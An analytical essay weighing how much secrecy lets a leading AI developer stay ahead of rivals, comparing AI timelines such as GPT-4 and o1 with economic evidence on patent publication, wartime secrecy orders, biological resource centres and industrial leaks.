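Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the US Army Cyber Institute, argues in a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that no company or country can hoard ideas in AI. He contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have built because the materials are scarce, even though the physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations. By contrast, chips are sold around the world, and AI ideas spread through papers, open models and researchers who move. He notes that the number of AI papers on one public server grew from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025. He adds that within weeks of the leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, hobbyists had adapted it in many ways, and a Google engineer wrote in an internal memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI."

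Most of this evidence concerns published ideas. The transformer and reinforcement learning from human feedback spread quickly because their inventors described them, and the LLaMA leak gave people a finished model, so none of these cases shows how fast a hidden method spreads. The better evidence for Dotterrer's position comes from cases where the developer hid the method. DeepSeek matched o1-preview on several tests in 4.3 months, though it had been working on the problem for some time. Academics, working from only an outline of AlphaFold 2's design, came close to matching it within seven months of the competition.

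Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times as large. By the simple lead formula, with effective compute growing tenfold a year, that equals a lead of 12 to 24 months. Adding the tenfold compute advantage that some leaders already have would put followers two to three years behind. No measurement in 2026 shows a gap close to that large for public models, though his prediction may have been early rather than wrong.

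Aschenbrenner and Dotterrer agree that ideas leak now. Aschenbrenner wrote that anyone could pick up the secrets at a San Francisco party, and that China would obtain key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. They disagree about whether companies could stop the leaks and whether the secrets would then be worth much. Aschenbrenner wants much stricter protection, while Dotterrer thinks the advantage will go to whoever puts widely known ideas to use fastest.

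The history of GPT-4 and o1 somewhat supports the view that secrecy delays rivals, if the company hides the model itself as well as the method. The first open model to match GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index came about 21 months after GPT-4's main training ended, and GPT-4 was not public for the first seven of those months. In o1's case, DeepSeek's R1 came about 14 months after the first reports of Q*, and OpenAI announced nothing for the first ten. Once each model was public, rivals could see that the goal was reachable and could train on the model's answers.

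These intervals overstate the effect of secrecy. OpenAI was still developing its reasoning method in late 2023, so it could not have released o1 then. Limited compute also slowed developers who wanted to match GPT-4. Buck and Anders expect such long waits to become rare, because a company can't sell a model it hides, unless one company gets well ahead of the others. That company could then delay releases again, and they think inside information would become much more valuable.

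### Staff who change employers

An embargo on a paper doesn't stop a researcher from taking the method to a competitor. The experts RAND consulted agreed that a company's own people were among the main risks to its secrets, and that it needed careful policies for departing employees. Researchers who move also know which experiments failed, and this may save their new employer more compute than the published method would.

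Staff seem to move between the leading companies often. Fortune (2026) described prominent departures from Google DeepMind in a year when its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release deadlines. Gossip also passes between companies, and Buck reports hearing a lot about one company from friends at another.

Less knowledge probably reaches China through this channel. Dotterrer cites an analysis of R1's roughly 200 authors, which found that nearly all had studied at Chinese universities and almost half had studied nowhere else. He also cites figures showing that fewer top researchers moved between countries in 2022 than in 2019. Where people studied doesn't show where they worked or whom they talk to, but DeepSeek apparently did not depend on hiring people trained at American universities. One of Buck's readers likewise believed that much more knowledge flows between the leading laboratories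 than from them to open developers. If so, secrecy does little to slow the closest rivals and mainly lengthens a laboratory's lead over developers with fewer contacts.

### Secrets that nobody has counted

Estimates of the value of secrecy rely on secrets that later came out. Buck could include examples such as early knowledge of the Chinchilla rules because outsiders eventually learned of them. A method that one company has used quietly for three years would be missing, so such estimates are probably too short. Employees know about more of these methods, but company rules and loyalty limit what they can say, and Buck doesn't state how many employees were asked.

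The experts also have interests. Security specialists tend to see leaks as serious, and a researcher who has chosen to work outside the companies may prefer to think that outsiders miss little. OpenAI benefits if the public sees its silence as a safety measure. Dotterrer wants the army to adopt commercial models faster, which is easier to justify if ideas can't be kept secret.

Google DeepMind could partly check how much time its six-month embargo on papers gains. It knows when it embargoed each paper and could compare that date with when a rival published the same method or released a model that used it. If rivals usually did so within the six months, the embargo gained less time than its length suggests. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know which papers DeepMind held back or when.

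## Natural experiments on disclosure in other technologies

Outsiders can't check what Google DeepMind gains from its embargo, but economists have made similar checks on patents, cell lines and laboratory mice, mostly using natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event, such as a new law, that changes one thing for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to how either group was doing. Comparing the two groups then works roughly like a trial that assigns people at random.

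Both groups may be changing anyway, so economists compare the changes, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose American patents get 10 citations each before a law and 13 after it, while European patents, which the law doesn't affect, go from 8 to 9. Economists credit the law with two of the three extra citations, because American patents would presumably have gained one without it. The method fails if the two groups would have changed by different amounts without the law.

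AI has had no natural experiment in which disclosure changed and little else did. OpenAI stopped describing its methods with GPT-4, but GPT-4 also took far more compute than GPT-3. DeepSeek published R1's method together with the model's weights, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

### Publishing patents sooner

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in exchange for a public description of the invention. In 2000 the US patent office took about three and a half years on average to grant a patent, and applicants could keep their applications secret until the patent was granted. Under the American Inventors Protection Act, the office began publishing most applications 18 months after filing, for those filed on or after 29 November 2000. This change is the closest parallel to a rule that would make AI developers publish their methods sooner.

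Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American patents with European applications for the same inventions. The European Patent Office published applications after 18 months both before and after the American law, so the European applications show what would have happened without it. The law brought publication forward by about two years on average, or about a year and a half according to the paper's 2023 version.

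They measured diffusion by citations from later patents to earlier ones. American patents received 14.7% more citations than their twins in the ten years after disclosure. The wait for the first few citations fell by 22 to 25% (25 to 29% when measured as a difference in logarithms).

Publishing patents 18 to 24 months earlier brought follow-on inventions forward by perhaps three to seven months. The first citation had arrived 30 to 33 months after filing, so a 22% cut in that delay is about seven months. A plain before-and-after comparison of all American patents gives only three or four. If AI papers followed the same proportion, a six-month embargo would delay followers by one or two months, though patents are a distant comparison. The simple lead formula gives one to three months.

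Some of the speed-up is mechanical, because an inventor who would have done the same work anyway may now cite an application that used to be secret. But other checks suggest that publication did have an effect. Citations did not rise for patents granted within 18 months, for which the law changed nothing. Companies' citations of their own earlier patents, which they could always read, did not rise systematically either.

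The estimate may also be too low, because American inventors could already read the European twins. When Hegde and colleagues instead used Japanese twins, which are published in Japanese, the time to the first citation fell by nearly twice as much. So part of the law's effect came from making public information easier to find and read. A clear write-up of a known AI method may help followers in the same way.

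Publication also seems to have reduced duplicated research. After the law, the most similar patents became about 2% less alike in their technical categories, while moderately related ones became up to 12% more alike. This would be expected if inventors dropped projects that a rival had already finished and borrowed more from neighbouring fields. However, Hegde and colleagues did not find the drop among the closest patents when they compared the patents' text.

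Applicants could opt out of early publication by giving up foreign patent protection, and 8.6% of successful applicants did. The law had larger effects in technical fields where more applicants opted out. If the same holds in AI, publishing the methods that companies guard most closely would help their rivals most.

The law's opponents, including 26 Nobel laureates who wrote to the Senate, feared that early disclosure would harm inventors. Bostrom raised a similar worry about forcing AI developers to publish. But Hegde and colleagues found that research spending rose by 4% at publicly listed companies whose patents the law made public about 16 months sooner than those of other companies. The rise was larger in fields where technology is replaced quickly, as it is in AI.

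This reassurance applies poorly to AI. Patent holders keep their monopoly after publication, and they could legally claim royalties for use between publication and grant. AI developers rarely enforce patents on training methods, so rivals can use a published method immediately and for free. Publishing an AI method should therefore spread it faster than publishing a patent spreads an invention, and should weaken the incentive to invent more.

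Researchers also disagree about how much people learn from patents. Hegde and colleagues cite the legal scholar Benjamin Roin, who argued in 2005 that patent disclosures do little to spread research. They also cite a 2003 simulation by Johnson and Popp, which predicted that the law would have a small effect in the short run and none in the long run. But Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical companies licensed inventions about 10 months sooner after the law. Kim and Valentine, who measured companies' exposure to the law differently, also found more citations and research spending. These later studies all rely on the same law, so they can't show whether publication would work as well elsewhere.

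### Ordering inventions into secrecy

In the Second World War the US patent office instead restricted disclosure. From July 1940 it could order an applicant to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm national defence. At first, applicants who disobeyed risked only their patent rights, but a law passed a year later added fines and up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 such orders, which covered technologies including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The office lifted almost all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

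The secrecy orders mostly ended together, so an invention from 1940 usually stayed secret for years and one from mid-1945 for months. This let Gross compare long and short periods of secrecy, measuring each secret patent against others from the same field and year. The orders delayed patents from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half extra years.

Later inventors cited secret patents from 1945 more often than those from 1940, which stayed secret longer. Among firms without wartime research contracts, a 1945 patent was nearly 15% more likely to be cited at least once. The gap came from inventions made three to four years later, then faded. The longer secrecy apparently prevented one round of follow-on work, after which inventors returned to the ideas.

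Gross found no such effect for wartime research contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. If that sharing explains the difference, secrecy mostly slowed firms outside the network. Secrecy at AI companies may likewise mostly slow open developers, because staff and gossip reach them less than they reach other leading laboratories.

The orders kept the inventions hidden. Gross listed words that first appeared in the titles of secret patents and tracked them in other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Their use jumped in 1945, when most of the orders ended. Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contain almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents.

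The comparison with AI also fails on that catalogue result, because a secrecy order could stop a firm from selling its invention, while an AI company can hide a method and still sell a model that rivals can learn from. The wartime orders therefore probably held followers back more than OpenAI's silence about o1 did. The orders also harmed the inventors, whereas an AI company chooses secrecy to protect its profits. Firms with many secret patents and no government contract became less likely to patent in the same field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960.

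Selection is the main weakness in Gross's design. Reviewers picked important inventions, and secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as comparable ones. If reviewers became stricter during the war, the 1945 patents would be better for that reason alone. Gross found little sign of this, but can't exclude it. Patents did not list citations until February 1947, so the citation data also omit the earliest follow-on work. A separate test that used new words in patent titles instead of citations gave similar results.

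### Easier access to research tools

Biologists who want to extend a result often need the cells or microbes used in it. Biological resource centres collect these materials, check that they are correctly labelled, and supply them to anyone. Like free training software, a centre saves each laboratory from making and checking a tool itself, and like a compute grant, it reduces the money a laboratory needs to start.

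It is hard to show that a centre storing research materials speeds up research, because important materials are more likely to end up there. Papers whose materials reached the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the largest centre, received over 220% more citations than similar papers in the same journals. To separate the centre's effect from the papers' quality, Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied three collections that moved to ATCC for reasons unrelated to that quality. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering ran short of money for theirs, and the keeper of the third changed jobs.

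Furman and Stern matched the 108 papers linked to the three collections with 108 others. After the move, citations of the linked papers rose by 57 to 135%, depending on the statistical model. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports a rise of 70% for papers in leading journals and 116% for those in lesser-known ones. A likely reason for the difference is that researchers had less confidence in results from lesser-known journals until ATCC had verified the materials.

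The size is striking because scientists could already get these materials from the smaller collections. The difference was that a large organisation now tested, stored and shipped them. Testing mattered a great deal because researchers had found that dozens of widely used cell lines were contaminated with another, HeLa. In AI, EleutherAI had a similar problem when it could not get the published code for Megatron-11B to work. A maintained library such as Hugging Face's TRL may therefore add a lot even when the method and some code are already public.

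Furman and Stern's figures can't be converted into months of lead, because a citation shows that somebody used a result but not that they finished sooner. Some researchers may also have switched to ATCC's material from a similar one, which would raise citations without adding research. Furman and Stern chose specialised collections with few close substitutes to limit this problem. The evidence comes from one centre and mostly from the early 1980s.

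Cost is a more basic difference. The average material in their sample cost $223, and an ordinary laboratory could use it immediately. Anyone can download Megatron-LM for free, but training a GPT-3-sized model with it still takes at least a million dollars of compute. Free software should therefore have effects like ATCC's on research with small models, where the remaining costs are low, but much weaker effects on who reaches the frontier.

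Some research tools are expensive because of legal terms rather than because they are hard to obtain. In the late 1990s the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) signed agreements that limited the restrictions patent holders could place on academics who used certain genetically engineered mice. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on papers about these mice with research that built on papers about other engineered mice, before and after the agreements.

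Murray and colleagues found significantly more follow-on research on the mice with looser terms. Most of the increase came from work in more varied directions, and new researchers entered the field. Scientists also created as many new engineered mice as before, so openness did not discourage the people who make them.

A compute grant probably has a similar effect. It brings in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and they try different things. This is useful but does little to close a gap with the leader, because a new entrant exploring an unusual idea isn't trying to match GPT-5. The mouse agreements also covered academics, who don't compete with a patent holder for customers. A company that gives its training software to a direct rival takes a larger risk, and the finding about new mice doesn't show how such a company would respond.

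### How fast industrial secrets leaked

Some knowledge spreads without publication. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to study how soon rivals learned of their new technology. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

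This was a survey, not a natural experiment, and a firm may not know exactly when a rival learned something, but it gives a rough estimate of the value of secrecy. If an AI leader's methods reach its followers a year late, the delay adds 5.7 months to its lead under the simple lead formula when algorithms improve threefold a year, and about two months when they improve by 30%.

Building on a technology takes longer than hearing about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures diffusion by citations and finds a typical lag of 3.3 years for science passing between firms and 4.8 years for technology in the same firms. Firms publish much of their science and keep more of their technology to themselves, so the difference is consistent with publication speeding diffusion, though scientific results may also be easier to build on for other reasons.

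AI capabilities spread much faster than either measure. DeepSeek's R1 appeared 14 months after the first reports of Q*. That is within the range Mansfield found for rivals to learn of a development decision, but by then DeepSeek had a finished model. An AI team can test a new method on a small model within days, while a manufacturer that learns of a rival's process may have to build a plant. The best open models are now three to ten months behind, so secrets that took a year to leak would arrive too late to explain how open developers keep up. Either AI secrets leak faster than industrial secrets did in 1985, or followers mostly rely on published work, copied outputs and their own ideas.
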